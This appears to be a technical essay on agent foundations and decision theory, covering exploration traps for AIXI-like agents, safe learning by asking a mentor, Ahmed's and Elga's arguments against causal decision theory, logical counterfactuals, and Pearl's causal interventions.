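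On day 0, trying the uncertain action is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, against 0.5 for the certain one, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the action on day 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action ever giving a reward falls to 1/103. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving rewards on day 1,000, the agent will collect only half the available reward from then on, even though this world has no traps and a failed trial loses only one day's reward.

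### A prior that enforces a policy

Changing the universal machine adds only a fixed amount to a predictor's error bound, but AIXI has no such protection. Leike and Hutter show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* using a "dogmatic prior".

Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as never leaving the room. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays 0 forever after the first departure. The new mixture is

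$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift the weight between them. Disobeying is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI will stay in the room as long as it expects more than one hundredth of the maximum reward there.

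The mixture $\xi'$ still gives every environment in the class a positive weight. The new machine needs about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits to run the old machine's programs, which is 7 bits here. In prediction, 7 extra bits would raise the limit on total squared error by about 2.4, but for an agent they can determine what it does for its whole life. To run the new machine's programs, the old machine needs a description of $\pi$, which is short if $\pi$ is simple. In that case, Hutter's proposal to admit only machines with short translators between them doesn't exclude the new machine.

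AIXI is thus optimal only relative to a machine. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. If the measure uses AIXI's own prior, AIXI gets the top score by definition. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score on the original measure, and there is a machine on which doing nothing gets nearly the top score. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has a definition of "natural" that rules them out.

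The threat works only because the agent considers worlds where its reward can stay at zero forever. An environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other with probability one by acting suitably. If the agent considers only ergodic environments with finitely many states, and looks further ahead as it ages, the best Bayesian policy is asymptotically optimal, whatever positive weights the agent initially gives those environments.

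### Recoverable worlds

Thompson sampling corrects AIXI's failure to explore enough by making the agent act on randomly drawn hypotheses. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value then tends to zero for any true environment in a countable class.

That result still measures the agent from wherever it has landed. To limit regret from the start, Leike and colleagues add a condition on the environment, recoverability:

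$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\mathbf{E}^{\pi^{*}}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\;\to\;0 .$$

The left-hand term is the value still available at step $t$ to an agent that has followed the best policy $\pi^{*}$ all along. The right-hand term is the value available to an agent that has followed some policy $\pi$, however bad, and can now switch to the best one. The difference goes to zero in a recoverable world but stays at 1 in the two-door world. Given recoverability and some mild conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, although the theorem does not establish how fast the average loss shrinks.

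The discounting determines how demanding this condition is. Suppose that undoing a mistake takes ten steps without reward, after which the agent gets 1 per step again. If each step has 90 percent of the weight of the one before, the agent loses $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent, of the remaining value no matter how late the mistake happens, so the world is not recoverable. Leike and colleagues also consider weights of $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, under which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. With these weights, the agent loses about 5 percent if it makes the same mistake at step 10,000 and 0.5 percent at step 1,000,000.

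### What thorough exploration does to the explorer

Many theorems about reinforcement learning assume ergodicity or something like it. Cohen and colleagues study asymptotically optimal agents without that assumption. They prove that, with probability one, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some time on the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, as they put it, incapacitated, since an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself has lost much of its power to act.

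The proof for strong asymptotic optimality has two steps. First, suppose the agent has tried some course of action a number of times and will never try it again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again, and the same argument applies after every further try. Second, if each try carries at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destruction, the chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is 0.7 percent for a 1 percent risk and 500 tries.

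The first step requires the agent's actual rewards to stay below the maximum, because an agent already receiving the maximum reward has nothing to gain by checking other options. The three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues consider most interesting, including Thompson sampling, try everything even without this condition. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

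The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen. It also concerns agents that must succeed in every computable environment, including absurd ones where jumping off a cliff for the five-hundredth time leads to paradise. An agent that rules out such environments can survive, but it isn't guaranteed to do well in them. AIXI may survive because it stops exploring, which had looked like a defect.

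### Entropy, damage and the price of a bit

Traps are common in a physical world. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) describe entropy roughly as the number of bits needed to identify a system's state at a chosen level of detail, and say its main role in physics is to measure how much work the system can do. Very few arrangements of a camera's parts make a working camera, so almost any hard blow will break it and no further blow will repair it.

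Repair is possible, but it takes spare parts, free energy (energy that can still do work) and something able to carry it out. A robot in a well-stocked workshop may live in a nearly recoverable world for years, but if it burns down the workshop, it loses the means to repair its mistakes.

When the supply of free energy is limited, the theorems' guarantees remain true but don't measure how much the agent achieves before the supply runs out, which is all that matters in such a world. Suppose every step uses at least some minimum amount of energy and rewards stop when the supply runs out. Every policy then eventually earns 0 reward forever, so the recoverability condition holds, and regret is sublinear because the total reward is limited. Even an agent that wastes its whole supply on the first day satisfies both.

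Thinking uses free energy too. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum cost for erasing information. Before erasure a memory cell may hold 0 or 1, and afterwards it holds 0 whatever it held before. Its entropy falls by one bit, which Ebtekar and Hutter convert to $k_B\ln 2 = 9.57\times10^{-24}$ joules per kelvin, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, and at temperature $T$ this means absorbing heat of at least

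$$k_B T\ln 2 = 9.57\times10^{-24}\times 300 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

at 300 K, about room temperature.

This amount is negligible for an agent that only has to overwrite its camera images, but it adds up in exhaustive planning. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per step, a plan for 50 steps has $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible futures. Erasing one bit for each would take about 3.6 billion joules, roughly a month's electricity for an American household. For 100 steps, it would take $4.6\times10^{39}$ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 380,000 years. A machine can avoid erasing by keeping its intermediate results, or by running the calculation backwards to clear them, but it then needs more memory or more time.

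AIXI's formula ignores the time and energy that computation takes, and it assumes the environment waits until the agent has finished. Leike and Hutter proved that finite computation cannot approximate AIXI, so no finite supply of energy would be enough. For a real agent, taking time to think is an action with consequences, and it can lead into a trap, as when a self-driving car leaves the road before it has finished computing the best turn.

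### Discounting and pessimism

One response to traps is to discount future reward. This keeps total value finite, but it makes some traps more attractive. If each step has 90 percent of the weight of the one before, an extra 0.0003 of reward today outweighs the loss of all reward from step 100 onwards. An agent that knew its world perfectly would accept permanent ruin in exchange for that small gain. Leike and colleagues note that in a world without recovery, even the best discounted policy can have linear regret for this reason. Discounting replaces the assumption that mistakes are reversible with the assumption that nothing important happens beyond the agent's horizon.

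Pessimism, by contrast, gives bad possibilities more influence than their probability warrants. Cohen and colleagues list several versions, including choosing the action with the best worst case among plausible models, penalizing variable rewards, and taking only actions from which the agent can probably return. None of these helps the agent choose between the two doors, because the worst case is the same behind both. A pessimist needs an option it already knows to be tolerable, such as staying in the corridor. It also needs a set of plausible worlds that includes the true one but excludes those in which the corridor is deadly too. Even then, it may never discover better options.

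### Asking a mentor

An agent can also leave exploration to a mentor who knows the dangers. In 2019 Kosoy proved that, in worlds with finitely many states, such an agent approaches optimal reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, extends the idea to all computable environments. It hands control to its mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor need not be able to explain what is dangerous. People avoid many fatal sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and Mentee benefits from this.

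Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show how much such results depend on the mentor being learnable. In their setting, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. An agent that runs a 0.1 percent risk 1,000 times has only a 37 percent chance of survival. They prove that in general an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, an agent can avoid both outcomes.

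Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, add ordinary rewards and allow infinitely many states. Their agent may never see the same state twice, so it has to transfer what it learns. They assume local generalization, which for the risk of catastrophe is the condition

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\;\leq\;L\,\|s-s'\| .$$

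Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. If the mentor's action in state $s'$ was safe, it is probably almost as safe in a similar state $s$. A doctor who has learned to treat a patient with a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray can usually treat one with a 3.1-millimetre spot.

At each step, a standard learning algorithm suggests an action. The agent takes it if it has a record of the mentor taking that action in a nearby state. Otherwise it asks for help and does what the mentor does. It also asks at random moments to keep the learning algorithm supplied with examples. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the number of questions and the regret grow more slowly than time. They measure regret by comparing the agent with the mentor when both start from the same state and follow their own paths. An agent that ends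 up in hell while its mentor is in heaven has enormous regret, whereas asymptotic optimality would not count this against it. The agent has no regret if it follows the mentor through the wrong door.

The main factor in both bounds is $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring the other factors, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to 1 percent after $10^{8}$ steps in one dimension and after $10^{44}$ in ten. The agent must also observe the state fully and measure perfectly how far that state is from the ones it has asked about, which amounts to always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem and do not consider the algorithm ready for use.

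Instead of assuming that the whole environment is recoverable, the mentor theorems assume that a trustworthy person is always available as a mentor and that danger changes gradually from one situation to the next. Plaut and colleagues would like to do without the mentor, and suggest that an agent might learn caution from bad experiences short of catastrophe, as people do after serious food poisoning. This would work only for dangers that the agent first encounters in a milder form.

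## Choice when the past determines the act

Theorems about regret compare what an agent did with what it could have done instead. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together allow only one of those acts. A decision theory can still rank the alternatives, but it must specify what else would be different if the agent did something that the past and the laws rule out.

This is especially hard for CDT, which holds fixed everything the act doesn't influence. Ordinary acts don't influence the distant past or the laws of nature, but an agent that holds both fixed has only one act left to consider.

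### A bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed built a bet around this difficulty. *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents a version in which Suzie chooses between two bets on a proposition P by raising or lowering her hand. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, but she doesn't know which act the past has determined.

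| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Lower her hand | win $1 | lose $10 |

Nothing Suzie does now influences P, so CDT gives it the same probability $p$ for both acts:

$$EU(\text{raise})=10p-(1-p)=11p-1,$$

$$EU(\text{lower})=p-10(1-p)=11p-10.$$

Raising her hand is worth $9 more than lowering it for every value of $p$, so under CDT she should raise it. But if she raises it, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. Suzie can work this out in advance, and a bookmaker who kept offering the bet could take a dollar from her every time she followed CDT.

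CDT gives some weight to the outcome in which Suzie wins $10. She can win it only by raising her hand when the past and the laws of nature determine that she lowers it, which would require a law to fail. Raising her hand is therefore a bet, at 10 to 1, that the laws will fail in the next few minutes, and Suzie is certain that they won't.

The payoffs have the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many philosophers still take both boxes. They seem less willing to defend raising the hand. *Causal Decision Theory is false* reports that everyone who heard the case, in seminars and pubs, preferred lowering it. Those who defended CDT denied that it recommends raising the hand.

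### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no small adjustment to CDT will solve the problem. The proof covers every suppositional theory. These theories value an act by supposing that the agent does it and averaging over what might then be true. Supposing act $A$ replaces the agent's probabilities $P$ with new ones, $P_A$, which give $A$ a probability of 1. EDT and CDT are both suppositional theories, but they calculate $P_A$ differently.

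Elga uses two cases in which you either raise your hand or keep it down:

- **Betting on the laws.** D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and you think D is more likely true than false. Raising your hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. You care only about being right, which is worth 1.
- **Newcomb on the past.** H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that you now raise your hand. You would like H to be true, which is worth $M$ to you. You would also slightly prefer to keep your hand down, which is worth $T$.

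When betting on the laws, a causalist wants to raise the hand, because D is probably true and the act has no influence on it. In Newcomb on the past, the causalist wants to keep the hand down, because H is already true or false and doing so adds $T$ either way.

Supposing each act gives these probabilities:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise it | $a$ | $b$ | 0 | $c$ |
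| Suppose you keep it down | 0 | $d$ | $e$ | $f$ |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true, H must be true if you raise your hand and false if you keep it down. The proof then takes three steps.

1. In betting on the laws, raising is worth $a$ and keeping the hand down is worth $d+f$. The causalist verdict requires $a>d+f$.
2. In Newcomb on the past, raising is worth $M(a+b)$ and keeping the hand down is worth $Md+T$. The causalist verdict requires $a+b-d<T/M$. This has to hold however small $T$ is compared with $M$, so $a+b\leq d$.
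3. Together these give $a>d+f\geq d\geq a+b\geq a$, so $a$ would have to be greater than itself.

Suppose you are 90 percent sure of D. If you remain 90 percent sure whichever act you suppose, H has a probability of at least 0.9 if you raise your hand and at most 0.1 if you don't. With $M$ at 1,000,000 and $T$ at 1,000, raising your hand is worth at least 900,000 and keeping it down is worth at most 101,000, so you raise it. If you instead give H a probability of 0.5 under both acts, $a$ is at most 0.5 and $d$ is exactly 0.5. Denying D is then worth at least as much as endorsing it, even though you are 90 percent sure that D is true.

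A defender of CDT must therefore give up the verdict about the laws, the verdict about the past, or the whole family of suppositional theories. Elga, who accepts CDT, thinks each option is workable but regrets having to choose.

### Giving up the bet on the laws

Any reply has to specify what would have been different if you had chosen differently. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, lists four plausible claims that cannot all be true in a deterministic world:

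- If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken.
- If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- If you had chosen differently, something would have been different.
- If two things would have been true had you chosen differently, then anything that follows from them would have been true too.

David Lewis rejected the claim that our laws of nature would still hold if you acted differently. On his 1979 account, the nearest world in which you act differently matches ours until shortly before the act. Then a small miracle, perhaps one extra neuron firing, breaks our laws just enough to produce the different act. Most causal decision theorists use this account by default. Because it holds the past fixed, it gives the causalist verdict in Newcomb on the past.

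Causal decision theory (CDT) also permits you to bet against your own beliefs about the laws. Suppose D, a claim about what the laws are, is true and you endorse it. If you had denied it, a miracle would have occurred, so D would have been false and your denial correct. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) sets out the full argument, which shows that denying D would win whenever endorsing it would. Denial is therefore at least as likely to win, so CDT permits it however confident you are of D.

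The account also has strange results outside betting. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, repeats the philosopher Cian Dorr's example of Frank, who has spent his career correctly defending a deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank's career would have been a mistake.

One could accept the verdict by holding that acts do influence the laws. Elga mentions that Adam Bales is sympathetic to this idea, on the view that laws merely summarize everything that happens, including what people do. Even on that view, denying a well-supported theory seems to be an ineffective way to make it false.

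### Giving up the second box

Dorr keeps the laws and gives up the claim about initial conditions. If you had acted differently, history would have looked the same at the scale of tables and people, but its microscopic details would have been different all the way back. Suzie then reasons correctly, because if she raised her hand, the past would have led her to raise it. In Newcomb on the past, you raise your hand, since H would be false if you didn't.

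Dorr's account has trouble with bets about the past. Williamson and Sandgren describe a scientist who is convinced of determinism and, after many experiments, almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state. The scientist must endorse or deny this claim in print and cares only about being right. By the same reasoning as before, Dorr's account permits the scientist to deny it.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gets a similar result by rewording Suzie's bet. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, and yesterday's actual state of the universe together determine that she lowers her hand. On Dorr's account, the laws stay the same whatever she does, and the new wording refers to yesterday's state as it actually was. The proposition has the same probability under both acts, so CDT again picks the sure loss. Lewis's and Dorr's accounts each fail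 on bets about the things they allow to vary.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep the account of "what would have happened" but remove some outcomes from the calculation. Their selective causal decision theory excludes any combination of act and state that the agent knows would break a law of nature. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states for each act and calculates expected utility as CDT does. In Suzie's table, the only remaining outcome is losing $1 if she raises her hand and winning $1 if she lowers it, so she lowers it. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, no combination of act and state is impossible, so the theory still recommends taking both boxes.

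This theory depends heavily on certainty. Suppose Suzie is only 99 percent sure that P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. On average, people in her position lose 89 cents if they raise their hands and win 89 cents if they lower them. If she crosses out only outcomes she is certain would break a law, she crosses out nothing and raises her hand. Sandgren and Williamson consider lowering the threshold for crossing out, but then the advice may change when her confidence passes an arbitrary figure. They remain broadly neutral about this case.

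Kment avoids a sudden flip by combining EDT and CDT. On this theory, you evaluate an act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't affect. Let $q$ be the probability, on that assumption, that those facts determine whether you do $A$. Then

$$U(A)=q\,V_{E}(A)+(1-q)\,V_{C}(A),$$

where $V_E$ is the value EDT gives the act if those facts determine it, and $V_C$ is the value CDT gives it if they don't. Suzie is certain of determinism, so she follows EDT and wins her dollar. Someone who is certain that nothing determines the choice follows CDT.

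Under Kment's theory, anyone certain of determinism should also take one box in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. For such a person CDT never applies. The theory can also recommend denying a proposition that you believe. Suppose there are three possibilities:

| | Probability | Is theory L true? |
|---|---|---|
| L and the past determine that you deny L | 60 percent | yes |
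| L and the past determine that you assert L | 10 percent | yes |
| The laws are chancy and leave both acts open | 30 percent | no |

To evaluate asserting L, you set aside the first row, which leaves L with a probability of 10/40, or 1/4. To evaluate denying L, you set aside the second row, which leaves a probability of 30/90, or 1/3, that L is false. You should therefore deny L, although you are 70 percent sure that it is true. In Kment's version of the case, your act gives you no evidence about L, so under EDT you should assert it. Kment finds denial plausible on reflection, but denying L conflicts with the simple principle that made betting on the laws persuasive.

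James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, replies that Suzie faces no real decision. Whatever she does, she could not have done otherwise, so there is nothing she should have done instead. Joyce does not say this about every choice in a deterministic world. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which leave both acts open. Suzie has to use states that already settle her act, because her payoff depends on them.

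But if someone offered the walker a cent for correctly guessing what the past had determined, taking the umbrella would hardly stop being a decision. Sandgren and Williamson also give a case in which each state rules out only one of three acts:

| | Rules out A | Rules out B | Rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every state leaves two acts open, so even on Joyce's view there is a decision to make. If the states are equally likely, ordinary CDT gives A an expected value of about 33, and B and C about 7 each. But A yields 100 only in the state that rules it out, so anyone who takes A gets nothing, while anyone who takes B or C gets 10. It would be unhelpful for a theory to give no advice here, or to count the values of acts in states that rule them out.

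### Giving up a single way of supposing

Gallow's proposal keeps both the laws and the initial conditions fixed, but gives up the claim that everything implied by two such facts would also have been true. If you are 90 percent sure of D and 50 percent sure of H, you can then keep both figures when you suppose that your hand stays down. No probability function allows this, because D and H cannot both be true if your hand stays down, and the probabilities of incompatible propositions cannot add up to more than 100 percent. The proposal is therefore not among the theories that Elga's proof covers. Under it, an agent planning what to do can no longer freely combine two things that would be true if it acted.

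Williamson and Sandgren get a similar result with impossible worlds, which are descriptions that contain a contradiction. The nearest world in which you deny D has the same past and laws as ours, but you do what they rule out, so denying D wins only if D is actually false. They have to keep the contradiction small, because in a world where you both endorsed and denied D, you would win either way. They also offer a version without impossible worlds, in which you bet on whether the actual world obeys D. Your act then makes no difference to the bet, even if another act would have required other laws.

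McNamara argues that what we hold fixed depends on the question at issue. When you bet on the laws, the question is whether the laws are true, so you hold them fixed and endorse them. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the closed box, so you hold that fixed and take both boxes. Ahmed's bet on the past raises two questions, one about the past and one about the laws, and you cannot hold both answers fixed. McNamara merges them into one question so coarse that you hold nothing fixed. The theory then gives the same answer as EDT, and Suzie lowers her hand.

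These are the verdicts most people want, but they depend on which questions the theory treats as relevant. In Newcomb's problem, holding fixed whether the predictor is accurate would favor taking one box. McNamara excludes this question because the predictor's accuracy is not causally independent of the choice. The theory still needs a general rule for identifying the relevant questions, because otherwise its advice could change when the same bet is described in different words. Elga raises this difficulty for any theory whose method of supposing varies with context, especially when one choice combines both of the proof's cases.

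The proof also assumes that you bring the same probabilities to both cases. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* points out that they can change while you deliberate. Learning about the prizes makes you more confident that you will do one thing than another, and because your act is evidence about H, your probability for H changes too. You may become increasingly sure that you will raise your hand in betting on the laws, and that you will keep it down in Newcomb on the past. By the time you act, your probabilities differ between the two cases, so both causalist verdicts are possible.

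If you face both cases at once, you add their payoffs. Keeping your hand down gains $T$, while raising it gains the prize for endorsing D if D is true. Unless $T$ is larger than that prize, neither act is better in every state, so a causalist has no fixed commitment to defend. Fusco's reply shows that a causalist can be consistent, but it does not help Suzie. Raising her hand is worth $9 more at every value of $p$, so changing her probabilities during deliberation cannot change CDT's advice.

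### Chancy laws

If the laws involve chance, the past may leave both acts possible, but *Causal Decision Theory is false* argues that the problem remains. Suppose Q describes the distant past, and the laws make Q 20 percent likely if Suzie raises her hand and 80 percent likely if she lowers it.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | win $3 | lose $1 |
| Lower her hand | win $1 | lose $3 |

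Raising a hand pays $2 more than lowering it in either column, so CDT recommends raising it. On average, though, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1), and people who lower them win 20 cents. Such a bet is possible whenever the past makes one act more likely than the other, but if the connection is weak, the stakes can differ only slightly.

Chance does remove the certainty of losing that made Ahmed's original case so persuasive. Suzie could now win $3 by raising her hand without any law of nature being broken, just as someone who takes both boxes could find a million in the closed one. A causalist can therefore defend raising as firmly as taking two boxes. Kment's theory supports this if Suzie is certain that nothing determines her act, and Sandgren and Williamson leave thoroughly chancy laws for future work. Chancy physics may make little practical difference to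 a computer program, because engineers design computers so that random events in their circuits rarely change the output.

### When an agent knows its own program

EDT handles Suzie's bet easily. Given that she raises her hand, P has probability 0 and she loses $1. Given that she lowers it, P has probability 1 and she wins $1. This calculation requires both acts to have a positive probability. Suzie meets that condition even though she is certain of determinism, because she doesn't know which act the past has fixed. An agent that can read its own program may know which act is fixed, and so may not meet the condition.

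*Embedded Agency* illustrates the danger with the five-and-ten problem. A program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it has access to its own source code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

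1. Suppose S has a proof that the search will find. The program then takes the five.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
3. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that a standard formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S.

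Given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the five. The proof is correct, but it misleads the program because a logical "if" doesn't represent what would happen if the program acted differently.

The same thing can happen with probabilities. If an EDT agent becomes certain that it will take the five, the value of taking the ten is zero divided by zero. Its beliefs don't constrain that value, so a rule for assigning one could set it at $0 and make the five look best.

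One remedy is for the agent to choose at random on a small fraction of occasions. If it does so 1 percent of the time, it has at least a 0.5 percent chance of taking each bill. The agent can then calculate that taking the ten brings $10. This solves the five-and-ten problem, but it can remove the connections that distinguish EDT from CDT.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent defects, because defecting gets it 1 more whatever its twin does. An EDT agent that has not yet worked out what its program will do expects its twin to match it, so it values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1.

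Now suppose the agent knows that the program normally cooperates, and that each copy independently defects 1 percent of the time at random. A defection is then evidence only about the agent's own random draw, and the twin still cooperates with probability 0.99. Cooperating has an expected value of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and defecting has an expected value of 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98, so EDT recommends defection. If both copies used the same random numbers, their acts would still match and EDT would favor cooperation, but few agents can assume this.

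Random acts can also have different effects from deliberate ones. A shop may lose no customers if it raises its prices for one random day, but lose many if it raises them as a policy. Exploration is also dangerous if an option is a trap.

### Plans for a series of acts

An agent that acts repeatedly must also decide whether to treat its later acts as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter found two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of acts, but only one for CDT. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a_t$ the next act, $e_t$ the percept that follows it, and $\pi$ the agent's plan for this act and all later ones. The theories use different probabilities for the next percept:

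$$\text{action-evidential: } P(e_t\mid h,a_t)$$

$$\text{policy-evidential: } P(e_t\mid h,\pi)$$

$$\text{causal: } P(e_t\mid h,do(a_t))$$

Causal decision theory has only one extension to sequences of acts. This is because intervening on later acts cannot change an earlier percept, so intervening on the whole plan gives the same result as intervening on the next act.

All three theories agree if, given the history, neither the next act nor the plan is evidence about any hidden state that affects the percepts. AIXI meets this condition by definition, because its hypotheses take actions as inputs and contain nothing that could influence both actions and percepts. The theories can disagree when the agent is part of the world, because a predictor may then have read its program.

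Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem must look into the closed box before choosing. The predictor put £1 million in the box if she expected the agent to leave the £1,000 no matter what it saw, and her predictions are 95 percent accurate. Before looking, the agent thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, and the act of looking is not itself evidence either way.

| Plan | Policy-evidential value | Action-evidential and causal value |
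|---|---|---|
| Leave the £1,000 | 950,000 | 500,000 |
| Take the £1,000 | 51,000 | 501,000 |

Before looking, only the policy-evidential agent favors leaving the £1,000. Once it has seen what is in the box, its plan is no longer evidence about the contents, so all three theories favor taking the £1,000. The policy-evidential agent therefore makes a good plan and then abandons it, and an accurate predictor would expect that.

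### Varying the output of the computation

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, is designed to prevent this. The agent chooses the plan that looks best by the probabilities it held before observing anything, and follows that plan whatever it then sees. It leaves the £1,000 behind even when it can see that the closed box is empty. This makes the agent predictable, but it also requires it to give up money it could plainly take, for the sake of situations it knows are not actual.

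In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also change what the agent is choosing. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results. If its twin runs the same function, their outputs change together, so the agent cooperates. A predictor who ran the function would have predicted whichever output it gives, so the agent takes one box. But the agent strokes the kitten that an EDT agent avoids, because the parasite's presence does not depend on the function's output.

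The theory can handle Suzie's bet in the same way. Her brain runs some decision procedure because the past and the laws led it to. If that procedure returned "raise", the same past and laws would lead to a raised hand, so P would be false and she would lose $1. She therefore lowers her hand. This reasoning holds the past and the laws fixed and changes what follows from them.

That change is impossible in a stricter sense than a miracle, because the output of a fixed function on a fixed input is a mathematical fact. A statement about what would be true if such a fact were different is called a logical counterfactual. In ordinary logic, a false mathematical statement implies everything, so we can't use it to work out which other facts should change. Soares and Fallenstein consider logical counterfactuals a promising research direction, but there is no generally accepted theory of them.

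The gap matters whenever two programs are similar but not identical. The twin may run the same method in another programming language, or use a different method that usually gives the same answer. Let $r$ be the probability that the twin's output would change along with the agent's. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better than defecting by $r-(1-r)=2r-1$, so the agent should cooperate if $r$ is above one half. Functional decision theory has no general rule for finding $r$. Williamson and Sandgren, who use impossible worlds, need a similar rule to decide which contradictory world is nearest, but they do not defend a precise one.

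An agent could avoid the question by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't worked out, and conditioning on its possible outputs as EDT does. This works only while the agent is uncertain about its output. Once it has calculated what its program returns, every other output has probability zero.

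## Causes that precede their effects

Lewis's formula for CDT does not mention time. It gives weight to dependency hypotheses, and it allows hypotheses in which yesterday's events depend on today's act. Causal decision theorists normally exclude such hypotheses because they assume that causes come before their effects. AIXI has the same order built into its definition.

### Cutting a variable off from its causes

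The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard mathematics of intervention. A causal model is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. The variables with arrows into $V_i$ are its parents, or direct causes. According to the causal Markov condition, a variable whose parents have known values is independent of everything else except its own effects. The joint probability is then a product with one factor per variable:

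$$P(v_1,\ldots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid pa_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $V_i$. The intervention $do(V_i=x)$ replaces one factor with a rule that gives $x$ probability 1 and leaves the other factors alone. The causes of $V_i$ keep their old probabilities, and its effects follow from the new value.

Take the walker with the bad knee. Suppose the air pressure falls on 60 percent of days, and it rains on exactly those days. She takes the umbrella on 75 percent of low-pressure days and 12.5 percent of the others. One arrow runs from pressure to umbrella and one from pressure to rain:

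$$P(\text{pressure})\,P(\text{umbrella}\mid\text{pressure})\,P(\text{rain}\mid\text{pressure}).$$

It rains on only 30 percent of the days when she leaves the umbrella at home. But if she intervenes to leave it there, the middle factor drops out, the pressure keeps its usual probabilities, and the chance of rain stays at 60 percent.

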